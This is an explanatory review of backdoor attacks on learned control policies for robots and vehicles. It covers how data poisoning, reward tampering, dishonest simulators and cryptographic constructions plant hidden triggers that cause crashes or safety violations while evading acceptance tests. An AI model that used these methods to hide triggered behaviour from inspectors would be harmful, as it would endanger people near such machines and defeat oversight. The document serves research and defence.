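# Backdoors in Reinforcement Learning Systems That Control Vehicles and Robots: Risks to Safety and Society

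## What a backdoor in a learned control policy is

Engineers can train the software that steers a robot, drone or car instead of writing its rules by hand. One way is reinforcement learning (RL), in which a system learns by trial and error to choose the actions that earn the most reward over time. The training produces a policy, a function that turns what the machine senses into its next action. A backdoor, which many researchers call a Trojan, is behaviour that an attacker plants in a model such as a policy and that stays hidden until a trigger appears. The trigger can be any object, pattern, movement or word the attacker chooses.

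*Beware Untrusted Simulators* (Rathbun, Lin and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates a backdoor with two wheeled research robots that meet at a mock intersection. One follows a script in which it pauses at the edge for a random time, then drives straight across or turns right. The other runs a learned policy and has to wait its turn. With nothing unusual in view, it waits and then crosses safely. When the experimenters hang a small piece of foam in front of its camera, it accelerates and hits the other robot.

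The vocabulary of RL fits this case easily. The state is the full situation, including where both robots stand. The policy never receives that directly; it receives an observation, here eight successive images from a depth camera. Its action is a pair of numbers, the target speeds of the left and right wheels. The reward is a running score. The robot earned points for progress and 200 more for reaching the far side. It lost 5 for every time step it spent in the intersection before the other robot had crossed, 5 for every step within 0.6 metres of that robot, and 100 for a collision. It learned all this in a simulator, over two million time steps, because a virtual crash costs nothing, and the experimenters then moved the finished policy onto the real machine. In symbols, training looks for the policy $\pi$ with the highest expected return,

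$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t} \gamma^t r_t\Big],$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

A score like this puts a price on danger. Ten steps too close to the other robot cost 50 points and arrival brings 200, so a policy that shaves past can still come out well ahead. Safe RL deals with this by keeping a second account. Each step also carries a cost $c_t$ for dangerous behaviour, and training must hold the expected total under a set limit $\kappa$:

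$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t} \gamma^t c_t\Big] \le \kappa .$$

The intersection robot had no such limit, but a limit would not by itself have ruled out a backdoor. *PNAct* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) defines a backdoored safe-RL policy as one that acts like the best policy that respects the limit in ordinary states, and like the best policy that ignores it in triggered states. In the paper's illustration, a car normally drives around a hazard to reach its goal, but drives straight through the hazard when triggered. The reward need not fall when the trigger appears, so someone who watches only whether the machine finishes its job may see nothing wrong. A buyer who checks the cost limit only on ordinary runs doesn't learn whether the policy respects it when triggered.

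Researchers evaluate a backdoor by its clean performance and its attack success rate. Clean performance is how well the policy does its intended task when no trigger is present. Attack success rate is the share of triggered trials in which the policy does what the attacker chose, but studies define success differently. Rathbun and colleagues count a success when the action comes within a fixed distance of the attacker's target action. Guo and colleagues check whether the trigger raises the total cost and pushes it over the limit. A 90 per cent success rate on Rathbun and colleagues' measure does not mean that nine in ten triggered drives end in a crash.

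### From stop signs to reinforcement learning

Backdoors became a road safety concern through research on image recognition. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) used a standard network for finding and classifying traffic signs and a set of 8,612 images of US signs. They poisoned the training data, or tampered with it to change what the network would learn, by adding copies of some images with a sticker-sized picture on the sign and a false label. They trained three networks, one each for a picture of a yellow square, a bomb and a flower. These networks classified between 90.3 and 94.2 per cent of stop signs with stickers as speed-limit signs. On untouched signs, their average accuracy was 89.3, 87.1 and 90.2 per cent respectively, compared with 90.0 per cent for a network trained on unpoisoned data.

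Average accuracy makes the attack look slightly harder to detect than it was. The bomb trigger worked most often, but the network trained on it recognised only 76.3 per cent of clean speed-limit signs, compared with 88.3 per cent for the network without a backdoor. A buyer who checked the accuracy for each class would have had reason to be suspicious.

Gu and colleagues also stuck a yellow Post-it note on a real stop sign near their office and photographed it. The network labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95 per cent confidence. This tested perception on a single photograph, with no car involved, so it doesn't show how a vehicle would have behaved.

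Users who download a network often retrain part of it for a new task, so in their last experiment Gu and colleagues tested whether a backdoor survives retraining. They retrained a backdoored US network on clean Swedish signs, and the backdoor survived, though it was much weaker. The retrained network scored 74.9 per cent on clean Swedish images and 61.6 per cent on images with the trigger, while a network retrained from a clean US network scored 70.2 per cent on images with the trigger.

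Two years later, Kiourti, Wardega and colleagues (2019) presented in *TrojDRL* what they believed was the first Trojan attack on deep RL, which is RL that uses a neural network. They attacked policies that play Atari games. They could not reuse the stop-sign attack unchanged, because it depends on a false label and RL has no labels. A policy learns which action is right from the reward, so they had to tamper with the reward as well as the picture.

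### What a backdoor is easily confused with

Attackers can also fool a model that nobody has tampered with by searching for a small change to the input that causes an error. Researchers call the altered input an adversarial example, and Gu and colleagues describe such inputs as bugs in non-malicious models. The attacker has to use whatever odd pattern the search finds, whereas a backdoor lets the attacker choose the trigger in advance, so it can be as ordinary as a Post-it note. Gu and colleagues expect backdoors to remain possible even if adversarial examples are eliminated, because neural networks are designed to detect particular features and treat them specially. I would put more weight on that argument than on any single accuracy figure in their paper.

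Ordinary malware contains harmful instructions that an analyst can in principle read, but a backdoor of the kind described here adds no instructions. If the buyer specifies the network's design, the attacker can encode the hidden rule only in the weights, the many numbers set during training. The software that runs a backdoored policy can be identical to the software that runs one without a backdoor. Malicious code may still exist earlier in the development process. Rathbun and colleagues hid their attack in a simulator, so they recommend simulators whose code the user can inspect, while warning that inspection is not infallible.

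Natural Trojans, which are trigger-like weaknesses that a model picks up by accident, with no attacker, are harder to separate from planted ones. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), from a US intelligence research programme, gives the example of a model that always associates cows with grass because the two appeared together in its training pictures. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) describes such weaknesses as widespread in clean models and as dangerous as planted backdoors, and finds that defences built to catch planted backdoors largely miss them.

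Kiourti and colleagues include a test for the difference in their definition. A poisoned policy must perform about as well as a clean one when the trigger is absent and much worse when it is present, while the clean policy must perform about equally well in both cases. The last condition is needed because a trigger can also impair a clean model. In one of the 2017 stop-sign tests, the yellow square sticker cut the clean network's accuracy from 90.0 to 82.0 per cent. The backdoored network's accuracy fell to 1.3 per cent, so most of the drop came from the backdoor, but some came from the sticker itself. Kiourti and colleagues' test requires a clean policy for comparison, which a buyer who has only the finished product usually lacks.

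### Why control differs from recognition

Each action a control policy takes moves the machine and so changes what the policy observes and does next, whereas a sign classifier's mistake on one image doesn't affect the next. One wrong turn of the wheel can put a car in a position that the policy rarely encountered in training. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026) describe in *Safety in Embodied AI* how errors also spread between the parts of a machine, from a misread object to a bad plan to a dangerous movement and possibly physical injury.

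The loop can also work against the attacker, because a single bad action often does little and the policy may correct itself if its view returns to normal at the next step. Kiourti and colleagues therefore measured time to failure, the number of consecutive steps the trigger had to stay in view before the game-playing policy lost a life. A car at 50 kilometres an hour covers about 14 metres a second, so a trigger that needs two seconds to cause a failure has to work over nearly 30 metres of road.

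An attacker needs less precision to backdoor a control policy than an image classifier. Making a classifier read a stop sign as a speed limit takes one particular wrong answer, while almost any wrong action can wreck a drive. Kiourti and colleagues point out that random steering could be as harmful as a chosen manoeuvre. The trigger need not be visible. *Planning Stealthy Backdoor Attacks in MDPs with Observation-Based Triggers* (2025) describes an attacker who supplies the policy and later activates its backdoor through small changes in how the system responds to the policy's actions. A wheeled robot, for example, might roll slightly further than usual on a given command.

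Some machines turn a bad action into motion more directly than others. The intersection robot's policy set target wheel speeds. A car has more components between the policy's action and the car's motion. *A Survey on Reinforcement Learning Security with Application to Autonomous Driving* (Demontis, Pintor and colleagues, 2021) divides the car's work into perception, planning and control, and places most of the RL it reviews in planning, with other components carrying out the chosen action. A designer can also add an independent safety layer, such as a collision monitor, that can override the policy.

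### Who could plant one

Any claim that an attack works depends on a threat model, a set of assumptions about what the attacker knows, can access and can change. Possible attackers differ mostly in what they can change.

| Attacker | Can change | Usually cannot change |
|---|---|---|
| Contractor that trains the policy | Observations, actions and rewards during training, or the finished weights directly | The buyer's own acceptance tests |
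| Supplier of a pretrained model | The weights that the buyer downloads | The buyer's later retraining |
| Supplier of a training environment | Observations and rewards | The actions that the policy picks |
| Supplier of a simulator | How the simulated world responds, and surface details of what it returns | Rewards, if the buyer computes them separately |
| Supplier of recorded data | The examples in the data | The training procedure |
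| Insider or intruder | Whatever the access covers: training code, data in memory, the finished file | Depends on the post or the break-in |

The original worry was the contractor hired to do the training. Dolan-Gavitt told the news site Quartz that the growth of outsourced training had "set off alarm bells" for his group. Kiourti and colleagues treat the contractor as the strong attacker and the supplier of a tampered environment as the weak one. The weak attacker also has to be more careful, because the client can watch the training as it happens.

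Rathbun and colleagues object that most RL attacks since then have assumed the attacker has too much access. Some need control of nearly the whole training process, and others need malware that can access the training machine's memory. Common robotics simulators only receive actions and return states, while the user's own code calculates the reward, so a dishonest simulator developer could neither read nor alter the reward. Their attack works within those limits. More people could carry out an attack that needs less access, though a threat model is not evidence that anyone has done so.

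After a backdoor is planted, someone must usually also bring the trigger into the machine's surroundings at the right moment. Demontis and colleagues describe a variant, which they call targeted poisoning, that does not require this. The policy misbehaves in rare situations that arise by themselves, such as whenever a yellow car crosses the vehicle's path. The attacker needs no access to the vehicle or the road after training, but cannot control when or where the harm occurs.

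## What theory says about hidden triggers and testing

Guo and colleagues put their definition of a backdoored safe-RL policy into a formula. They divide all states into a normal set $\mathcal N$ and a triggered set $\mathcal T$, with no state in both. Let $\pi_s^*$ be the policy that earns the most reward within the cost limit $\kappa$, and $\pi_u^*$ the policy that earns the most while exceeding it. The backdoored policy $\mathring{\pi}$ switches between them:

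$$\mathring{\pi}(\cdot \mid s)=\begin{cases}\pi_s^*(\cdot \mid s) & \text{if } s\in\mathcal N,\\ \pi_u^*(\cdot \mid s) & \text{if } s\in\mathcal T.\end{cases}$$

An episode is one run from start to finish. Write $C_0$ for the expected total cost of an episode with no trigger in it, and $C_1$ for that of an episode in which the trigger appears at one or more steps. Guo and colleagues require

$$C_0 \le \kappa < C_1 .$$

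They count the policy as stealthy if $C_0$ stays within the limit and triggered episodes earn at least as much reward as ordinary ones.

The unsafe half of this policy maximizes task reward without regard for safety, but it is not optimized to cause harm, so on an open road the trigger might change very little. Nobody knows either optimal policy for a realistic task, so in practice Guo and colleagues use policies from ordinary training.

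A tester who averages the cost over many ordinary episodes gets an unbiased estimate of $C_0$, and more episodes make it more precise. These episodes give no information about $C_1$. Someone could replace the second line of the formula with any behaviour, from harmless to lethal, without changing $C_0$, because that line applies only when the trigger is present. The resulting safety figure is correct for ordinary episodes, but it is misleading if read as covering conditions the tester never produced.

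The average cost over all driving could stay within the limit even when triggered runs are included. Suppose the limit is 25, and the average cost is 20 for ordinary episodes and 520 for triggered ones. If one episode in a hundred contains the trigger, the overall average is 0.99 × 20 + 0.01 × 520 = 25. With or without an attacker, a limit on expected cost permits rare disasters as long as ordinary runs have a low enough cost, but a backdoor lets someone choose when those disasters happen.

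### The arithmetic of test driving

Suppose a car covers a million kilometres without a failure. If failures occur independently at a constant rate of $\lambda$ per kilometre, the chance of seeing none in $n$ kilometres is $e^{-\lambda n}$. A tester can rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, any rate that would make this chance smaller than 5 per cent:

$$e^{-\lambda n}=0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \lambda=\frac{\ln 20}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

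The clean record therefore shows that the ordinary failure rate is below about 3 per million kilometres. To show that the rate is below 1 per 100 million kilometres, the car would need to drive about 300 million kilometres without a failure.

Now suppose the policy has a backdoor, and that its trigger turns up by accident in one camera frame in $10^{12}$. A camera that takes 10 frames a second records 360 million frames in 10,000 hours, so the expected number of triggered frames is

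$$3.6\times10^{8}\times10^{-12}=0.00036 .$$

Fewer than one such test programme in 2,700 would encounter the trigger. To have a 95 per cent chance of encountering it by accident, the car would have to drive for at least 83 million hours, and longer if triggered frames come in clusters, as they would when an object stays in view for a second or two. The rate of one in $10^{12}$ is an assumption, because nobody can measure how often an unknown trigger occurs.

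At 50 kilometres an hour, driving the million kilometres takes 20,000 hours, and the expected number of triggered frames in that time is 0.00072. The bound of 3 failures per million kilometres holds for driving that resembles the test driving. It doesn't apply to a road where an attacker has put up the trigger, because the chance of meeting the trigger there is close to 1.

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, illustrate the same gap with a bank that buys a loan classifier from an outside firm. The bank can check the classifier's accuracy on a random sample of customers. This check misses behaviour on rare inputs, and a dishonest supplier can tell paying applicants how to change the requested amount slightly to guarantee approval.

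A rare trigger is also less likely to be discovered after the cars are sold. Ten thousand cars that each drive 2,000 hours a year record 720 billion frames, so a trigger that occurs once in $10^{12}$ frames would appear by accident in an average of 0.72 frames a year. A trigger that occurs once in a billion frames would appear in 720 frames a year, and the maker might start to see crashes it could not explain.

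A tester could search for the trigger instead of waiting for it to appear. A grid of 36 black or white squares has $2^{36}$, or about 69 billion, possible patterns, and trying ten a second would take more than 200 years. This figure overstates the difficulty for physical triggers, which have to work from different distances and angles. Rathbun and colleagues varied the position and size of theirs in simulation for this reason. If many similar patterns set off the backdoor, the tester has more chances to hit one. But the tester still has to guess that the trigger is a pattern on a grid, when it might be a movement or a word.

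### Proofs about tampered training

Tests of clean performance would expose a backdoor that spoiled ordinary driving. But Rathbun, Amato and Oprea (2024) proved in *SleeperNets* that, in theory, an attacker who can alter observations and rewards during training can avoid this damage, even though one network has to learn two contradictory behaviours.

Call the clean training environment $M$ and the tampered one $M'$. In $M'$ the policy sometimes receives a triggered version of its state, and the attacker adjusts the rewards around that step. In the triggered state, the adjustment cancels the value of whatever the action leads to later, so all that counts is whether the policy took the attacker's target action $a^+$. At the step before, it makes reaching the triggered state worth exactly as much as reaching the same state without the trigger. Let $V_\pi(s)$ be the return that policy $\pi$ can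 expect from state $s$ onwards. Then for every policy,

$$V^{M'}_\pi(s)=V^{M}_\pi(s)\ \text{ for } s\in\mathcal N, \qquad V^{M'}_\pi(s)=\pi(a^+\mid s)\ \text{ for } s\in\mathcal T .$$

A policy that takes the target action half the time in a triggered state has a value of 0.5 there, and one that always takes it has the maximum, 1. In normal states the tampering leaves every policy's value where it was. The two theorems follow, and together they amount to

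$$\pi \text{ optimal in } M' \iff \pi \text{ optimal in } M \text{ on } \mathcal N \ \text{ and }\ \pi(a^+\mid s)=1 \text{ on } \mathcal T .$$

Simpler tampering does not give this guarantee. Kiourti and colleagues' attack on game-playing agents used a fixed reward of plus one for the target action and minus one for anything else. *SleeperNets* gives two small counterexamples in which fixed rewards fail however large the attacker makes them. In one, if the discount factor is above 0.5, the later rewards from another action outweigh the attacker's reward, so the policy never learns the target action. In the other, the attacker's reward makes a slow route to the finish earn more than a fast one, so the policy performs worse at its ordinary task, which a tester could notice.

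To cancel future value, the stronger attack can require very large changes to the reward, and a client who scans the rewards for outliers might find them.

Rathbun and colleagues' simulator attack, which they call Daze, cannot touch the reward at all. If the policy takes the target action in a triggered state, training continues as though the trigger had not appeared. If it takes any other action, the simulator disregards its commands for a while and moves the robot at random. A robot that moves at random usually does badly, so the client's own reward function supplies the punishment. The theorems for Daze run in one direction:

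$$\pi \text{ optimal in } M' \;\Rightarrow\; \pi(a^+\mid s)=1 \text{ on } \mathcal T \ \text{ and }\ \pi \text{ optimal in } M .$$

The second part follows from the first. A policy that always takes the target action when triggered never enters the random phase, so for that policy $M'$ works just like $M$, and the best policy in one is also the best in the other. Until a policy has learned the target action, however, it loses reward because of the random phases. Daze therefore has no equivalent of the *SleeperNets* result that values in normal states stay equal for every policy, trained or not.

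Neither pair of theorems includes a cost limit. Policies that tie for the highest return in $M$ may differ in how dangerously they drive, and the proofs don't determine which of them training will find. These proofs show that a backdoor doesn't have to reduce the return, which is weaker than proving that training produces the policy Guo and colleagues define.

### How well the assumptions hold

Both proofs describe the best possible policy, but real training rarely finds it. Engineers stop training when the policy is good enough or the computing budget runs out. The *SleeperNets* guarantee holds only "in the limit", and its reward adjustment depends on exact values that the attacker doesn't have, so the working version of the attack estimates them from finished episodes.

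An optimal policy that contains the backdoor is little use to an attacker if training never gets near it, and results vary widely. *SleeperNets* reports complete success in six simulated tasks. But when Rathbun and colleagues adapted its attack to three simulated robots with continuous controls, the policy came close enough to the target action in at most 7.5 per cent of triggered states. They suggest that attacks through the reward may need a new design for such controls.

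Imperfect training also helps the attacker, because the client doesn't know the optimum either. If a backdoor lowers the reward by a few points, the client can attribute the drop to an unlucky training run.

The assumption that triggered states never occur naturally can't be strictly true of a trigger made from foam or paint, which might turn up anywhere. *SleeperNets* needs this assumption so that the attacker's reward and the task's own reward never conflict in the same state, but notes that attacks can still work if triggered states are merely rare in training. *Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors in the Neural Activation Space* (2024) drops the assumption and studies triggers built from ordinary conditions that very rarely occur together, so a defence that looks for strange objects would miss them.

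In the intersection task, the attacker loses very little by this. An arrival was worth 300 points more than a collision. If the trigger occurs by accident at one step in $10^{12}$, and each time turns an arrival into a collision, the expected loss over a run of 1,000 steps is 0.0000003 points. Rathbun and colleagues' untampered policies scored an average of 238.4, with a standard deviation of 2.1, so no feasible number of test runs would detect a loss that small.

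*Beyond Training-time Poisoning* (2025) proves a related result for an attacker who edits the weights of a trained policy. The result is an upper bound on how much the edit can change the return. The less the edited connections contribute on ordinary inputs, the harder it is for a statistical test to detect the change.

Daze also assumes that random actions are never the best choice, since otherwise the random phase would not be a punishment. Rathbun and colleagues call this assumption weak, and it seems weak for driving, where random steering is almost always worse than deliberate steering. But the formal version requires some policy to do better than random in every state, so it fails if all actions are equally good in even one state, such as when a car can no longer avoid a crash. Rathbun and colleagues argue that the results should still hold as long as the policy has some chance of later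 reaching a state where random actions do hurt. That argument is informal but convincing for vehicles, and of the three assumptions, this is the one defenders can least count on to fail.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Daze and *SleeperNets* hide a backdoor from someone who measures return. Their theorems don't cover an inspector who feeds the policy unusual inputs or examines its weights. Goldwasser and colleagues asked whether a supplier could hide a backdoor from every practical inspection. Their definition borrows from cryptography. Let $h$ be an honestly trained classifier and $\tilde h$ a backdoored one, and let $A$ be any efficient test that outputs 1 when it flags a backdoor. The backdoor is undetectable if

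$$\big|\Pr[A(h)=1]-\Pr[A(\tilde h)=1]\big|\le \mathrm{negl}(n),$$

where $n$ sets the difficulty of the underlying problem, roughly as the length of a key does, and $\mathrm{negl}(n)$ shrinks faster than one over any polynomial in $n$. "Efficient" means that the running time grows no faster than some polynomial. An inspector with unlimited computing power might still succeed.

What researchers could prove about hidden backdoors depends on what the inspector can see. A black-box inspector can only submit inputs and read the outputs. A white-box inspector also has the weights and the training data. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) points out that a white-box inspector can therefore do everything a black-box inspector can, and more.

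The result covers any classifier when inspectors have only black-box access. The backdoor uses a digital signature, a string that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The supplier adds a signature check to the classifier. If part of an input is a valid signature for the rest, the check sets the output. Otherwise the classifier works as before. To find an input on which the backdoored classifier differs from the original, an inspector would have to forge a signature. The only assumption is that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Nobody has proved that they exist, but much of modern cryptography depends on them.

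This construction does not disguise the signature check, so someone who reads the network's description may well see it. Goldwasser and colleagues hide a backdoor from white-box inspectors in only two narrow families of model. The first is random Fourier features, a method in which the first layer's weights are random numbers that training never changes. The supplier runs the client's chosen algorithm honestly on the client's own data and tampers only with the source of random numbers. The substituted numbers look random but contain a secret direction, and shifting the input slightly along it reverses the classification. Distinguishing them from genuine random numbers is as hard as certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions). Cryptographers also use these problems to build codes meant to withstand quantum computers. The second family is networks with a single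 hidden layer of random weights and a standard on-off response called ReLU. The proof for these networks relies on the difficulty of sparse PCA, the problem of finding a faint pattern that involves only a few of many variables.

Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, "detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible." Their theorems prove this for black-box inspectors in general, but for white-box inspectors only in those two families. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) notes that the white-box proof depends on a single layer of weights drawn from a known random distribution, and that the work included no test on a real architecture.

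Later work has narrowed the gap. *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks* (2025) built a working signature version for image classification, though checking signatures took a lot of computing. Other researchers have extended white-box hiding to neural networks and language models using indistinguishability obfuscation, which scrambles a program to hide its inner workings. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* calls this technique impractical. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) claims provably undetectable backdoors in pre-trained image classifiers. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) claims a construction that no test could detect, even with unlimited computing power.

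These results are about classifiers, and they carry over to control policies unevenly. The signature idea applies to any function with inputs and outputs, including a policy. In the black-box proof, the inspector may submit any input, even images that no road could produce. A test driver has less access than that, and so can't find a backdoor that the inspector can't find.

Delivering the trigger is harder, because a signature has to reach the network almost bit for bit, and a camera that photographs a sign through rain will not preserve it. Goldwasser and colleagues mention that error-correcting codes could make the backdoor less brittle. Even so, a cryptographic trigger is more useful to an attacker who can write to a car's digital inputs than to one who has only a sticker. The white-box proofs apply even less well to RL policies, because the secret sits in a layer that is not trained,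 and deep RL normally trains every layer. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether such a secret could survive further training.

They show that the signature version of the backdoor can survive retraining. More generally, they show how to rebuild any network, at similar size, so that further training by gradient descent, the usual method of adjusting weights, changes nothing in it. The backdoor in the *BadNets* traffic-sign network lost much of its effect when users retrained the network. Retraining would not weaken a backdoor in a network rebuilt this way, but the buyer would also find that the network had learned nothing new, which ought to make them suspicious.

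A crash investigator who has one recorded input that triggers a backdoor built with random Fourier features could use it to trigger the model on any other input. If the backdoor was built with signatures, the recorded input proves that the backdoor exists but does not help anyone produce a new trigger.

### A limit on the attacker

In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) argues that some of this pessimism is unwarranted when an attacker plants a backdoor only by poisoning data. In that case, the rule for what counts as a trigger reaches the model only through the labels on the training examples, so the training process must have learned the rule from those examples. A defender who has the model's weights and just as many labelled examples can run the same process and learn the rule too. If a rule is too hard to learn from examples, the attacker can't plant it this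 way.

Kaneko tested this on four language models with two secret rules. For the first rule, which was learnable, the attacker's model reached 86 to 94 per cent accuracy with 10,000 triggered examples, and the defender recovered the rule with 85 to 93 per cent accuracy. For the second, a standard hard problem from cryptography, both stayed at about 50 per cent, which is chance, although the attacker's model had partly memorised its training examples. The argument does not apply to Goldwasser and colleagues' backdoors, because they are inserted through the weights or the random numbers.

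The argument was not made for control policies, and RL has no labels. Kaneko extends it to any data that someone could compute from labelled examples, including tampered human preferences used to train a language model. Tampered rewards look similar to tampered preferences, but RL data also depend on what the policy does during training, so extending the argument to RL would need its own proof.

The larger, practical difficulty is that the defender needs examples of the trigger, and Kaneko says that having the weights alone does not provide them. He suggests getting them from deliberate attack exercises or from investigations after an incident. For a car, the incident would be a crash, and a single crash may yield far fewer examples than the attacker used.

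### From the proof to the machine

The *SleeperNets* and Daze theorems cover which action the policy takes, not whether that action causes harm. Accelerating, for example, is harmless on an empty road. Unless the simulator included an emergency brake, the proofs also don't cover what happens when a real one overrides the policy. Guo and colleagues' definition has the same limit, since it counts only costs in the modelled environment.

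The proofs also treat a trigger as an exact change to the policy's input. In a real vehicle, an object has to produce that input through a camera lens, in changing light and at an angle the attacker doesn't fully control. Even if a policy is optimal in a simulator, neither its driving nor its backdoor is guaranteed to work outside it.

Impossibility proofs describe the best-hidden backdoor an attacker could build. A real attacker may build a much cruder one, which an inspector may find by looking inside the network. None of the theorems gives the probability that someone will tamper with a particular supplier's simulator, or that a foam cross seen through a noisy depth camera will still trigger the backdoor.

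## Experiments in simulation

The theorems show that the best possible policy can contain a backdoor and still behave well in ordinary use. Simulation experiments test whether real training, which stops short of the best policy, also produces a policy with a backdoor. Researchers can crash a simulated car as often as they like, so they can repeat an attack a hundred times and count the results. The backdoors worked in most published experiments, but video games and simulated driving differed greatly in how much tampering the backdoors needed and how much they reduced performance when the trigger was absent.

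### Games and simple control

Kiourti and colleagues trained agents to play Atari games and used a small patch in the corner of the screen as the trigger. The agents played about as well as untampered ones until the patch appeared, when they played much worse and soon lost lives. During training, the attacker could change the agent's observations and rewards, and in the stronger version of the attack, its actions as well. Tampering with as little as 0.025 per cent of the training data, or one step in 4,000, was enough. A client who inspected 1,000 steps chosen at random would have had a 78 per cent chance of finding no tampered steps.

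*SleeperNets* tests an attacker who changes observations and rewards but not actions. In six simulated tasks, ranging from video games to driving, the poisoned policies always took the target action when the trigger was present and earned about as much reward as clean policies when it was absent. But these agents chose from a short list of actions, so the attacker only had to make the policy prefer one of them. The same attack mostly failed on simulated robots with continuous controls. A vehicle's steering and speed also vary continuously, so success in games is a poor guide to what will work on a vehicle.

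### Agents with a safety limit

Safe RL might seem to offer some protection against backdoors. Jiang, Liu and Kong, in *Backdoor Attacks on Safe Reinforcement Learning-Enabled Cyber–Physical Systems*, tested this in 2024 on agents that learn from rules written in signal temporal logic. This is a formal language for statements about how measurements change over time. The rule for a robot that has to reach a goal without touching a hazard is

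$$\varphi = F_{[0,T]}(d_g<r_g)\ \wedge\ G_{[0,T]}(d_c>r_c).$$

Here $d_g$ is the distance to the goal and $d_c$ is the distance to the nearest hazard. $F$ means "at some time before $T$" and $G$ means "at all times until $T$". The robot must come within $r_g$ of the goal at some point and always stay more than $r_c$ from hazards.

Training needs a number rather than a verdict of true or false, so the rule becomes a score for how comfortably the robot satisfies it. In the simplest version the score is

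$$\rho=\min\Big\{\max_t\,(r_g-d_g(t)),\ \min_t\,(d_c(t)-r_c)\Big\}.$$

A robot that reaches the goal with 0.2 metres to spare but comes 0.1 metres too close to a hazard on the way scores −0.1. Jiang and colleagues use a similar but smoother formula, in which improving either margin raises the score. The score serves as the reward.

Their attack replaces the rule with its opposite whenever the robot is in a triggered state:

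$$\varphi' = G_{[0,T]}\neg(d_g<r_g)\ \wedge\ F_{[0,T]}\neg(d_c>r_c).$$

The robot is now rewarded for never reaching the goal and for touching a hazard at some point. This reward alone would teach the robot to seek out triggered states, which a tester would soon notice. The attacker therefore also penalizes the robot each time it moves from an ordinary state into a triggered one.

The trigger can be active or passive. An active trigger is a sensor reading that the attacker falsifies, such as one from an accelerometer that matters little for the task. A passive trigger is proximity to a hazard, so the attacker does not need to interfere after training. The policy drives normally until the hazard is near, then steers into it.

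During training, the attacker has to read the sensor data and alter the rewards, but does not need to know the learning algorithm. The attacker also has to alter the sensor data, but only in the active version. A strong attacker can also replace the robot's actions. Jiang and colleagues let the attacker tamper with 0.5 to 2 per cent of training steps. They tested the results on four courses in Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks from OpenAI, in which a simple robot has to reach a goal, circle inside a boundary, push a box or touch the correct button.

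They measured the violation rate, the share of 1,000 episodes in which the robot broke the safety rule. All their attacks had higher rates than two earlier methods, one of them adapted from *TrojDRL*. The strong attacks did best because they show the policy the harmful action instead of leaving it to discover one. Still, with 2 per cent of steps poisoned, one strong passive attack led to a violation in only 60.0 per cent of episodes. A weak active attack had a lower rate but took fewer steps to reach a violation.

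Policies with the active backdoor rarely broke the rule when nobody falsified the sensor, although violations became more common as the share of poisoned steps rose. The two earlier methods caused more violations without the trigger. This fits the theoretical result that fixed rewards, which *TrojDRL* used, can damage ordinary behaviour.

The passive version is less convincing as a hidden backdoor. A robot that works among hazards will eventually come near one, so an ordinary acceptance test that counted violations would include those the backdoor causes. Jiang and colleagues judge its stealth by how well the policy pursues the goal outside the trigger zone, where it closely matches a clean policy. This measure excludes the states in which a tester would find the fault.

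The active version stays hidden until someone uses it, but the attacker must then be able to falsify the machine's sensor readings. Jiang and colleagues argue that the system may overlook odd values from an unimportant sensor. Even if it does, an attacker with this much access might be able to falsify readings from an important one instead, and then would not need a backdoor.

Guo and colleagues object that the method needs a formal rule for each scenario, which limits where an attacker could use it. Their own attack, PNAct, needs no such rule, but the attacker has to train the whole policy and then supply it to the user. The attacker first trains a safe policy that respects the cost limit and a reckless one that pursues reward alone. The backdoored policy then learns to imitate the safe policy and differ from the reckless one in ordinary states, and to do the reverse in triggered states.

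In Guo and colleagues' experiments, a robot must reach a goal on a course with eight hazard zones and five vases. The robot is a car, a simple point robot or a four-legged "ant", and it receives a penalty for entering a hazard zone. The vases normally stand at random positions, and the trigger is one particular arrangement of all five. An attacker could create this arrangement by moving the vases, without touching the robot or its sensors.

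These results show the average reward and cost over 100 episodes, with a cost limit of 25. During training, the attacker inserted a triggered episode at intervals of ten. PPO-Lag, TRPO-Lag and RCPO are standard safe-RL methods, and any of them can train the safe policy that the backdoored policy imitates.

| Robot | Safe-RL method | Reward, no trigger | Reward, trigger | Cost, no trigger | Cost, trigger |
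|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | PPO-Lag | 14.97 | 20.98 | 21.08 | 32.11 |
| Car | TRPO-Lag | 17.46 | 26.53 | 18.58 | 37.80 |
| Car | RCPO | 17.95 | 24.74 | 16.28 | 41.89 |
| Point | PPO-Lag | 8.34 | 8.84 | 12.90 | 29.95 |
| Point | TRPO-Lag | 19.76 | 23.23 | 24.90 | 48.10 |
| Point | RCPO | 15.86 | 21.68 | 22.57 | 45.89 |
| Ant | PPO-Lag | 10.78 | 31.07 | 22.14 | 43.26 |
| Ant | TRPO-Lag | 30.34 | 33.61 | 20.99 | 29.25 |
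| Ant | RCPO | 25.07 | 34.29 | 19.66 | 27.76 |

In every row, the trigger raises the average cost from within the limit to above it. The trigger also raises the reward, because the robot takes shortcuts through the hazards.

The arrangement of vases might have made the course harder for any robot, so Guo and colleagues also tested policies without a backdoor on the same course. The average cost of the nine safe policies changed by at most 3.2 points. The cost of the backdoored car trained with RCPO rose by more than 25 points, so the backdoor accounts for nearly all of that increase.

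Without the trigger, the backdoored RCPO policies earned 6 per cent less reward than the corresponding clean policies for the car, 17 per cent less for the point robot and 13 per cent less for the ant. A buyer with a clean policy for comparison might notice a loss of that size, but might also prefer the backdoored policy because it looked safer. Four of the nine clean policies exceeded the cost limit on ordinary courses, while the backdoored versions in the table all stayed within it. Guo and colleagues suggest that learning to differ from the reckless policy made the backdoored policies more cautious.

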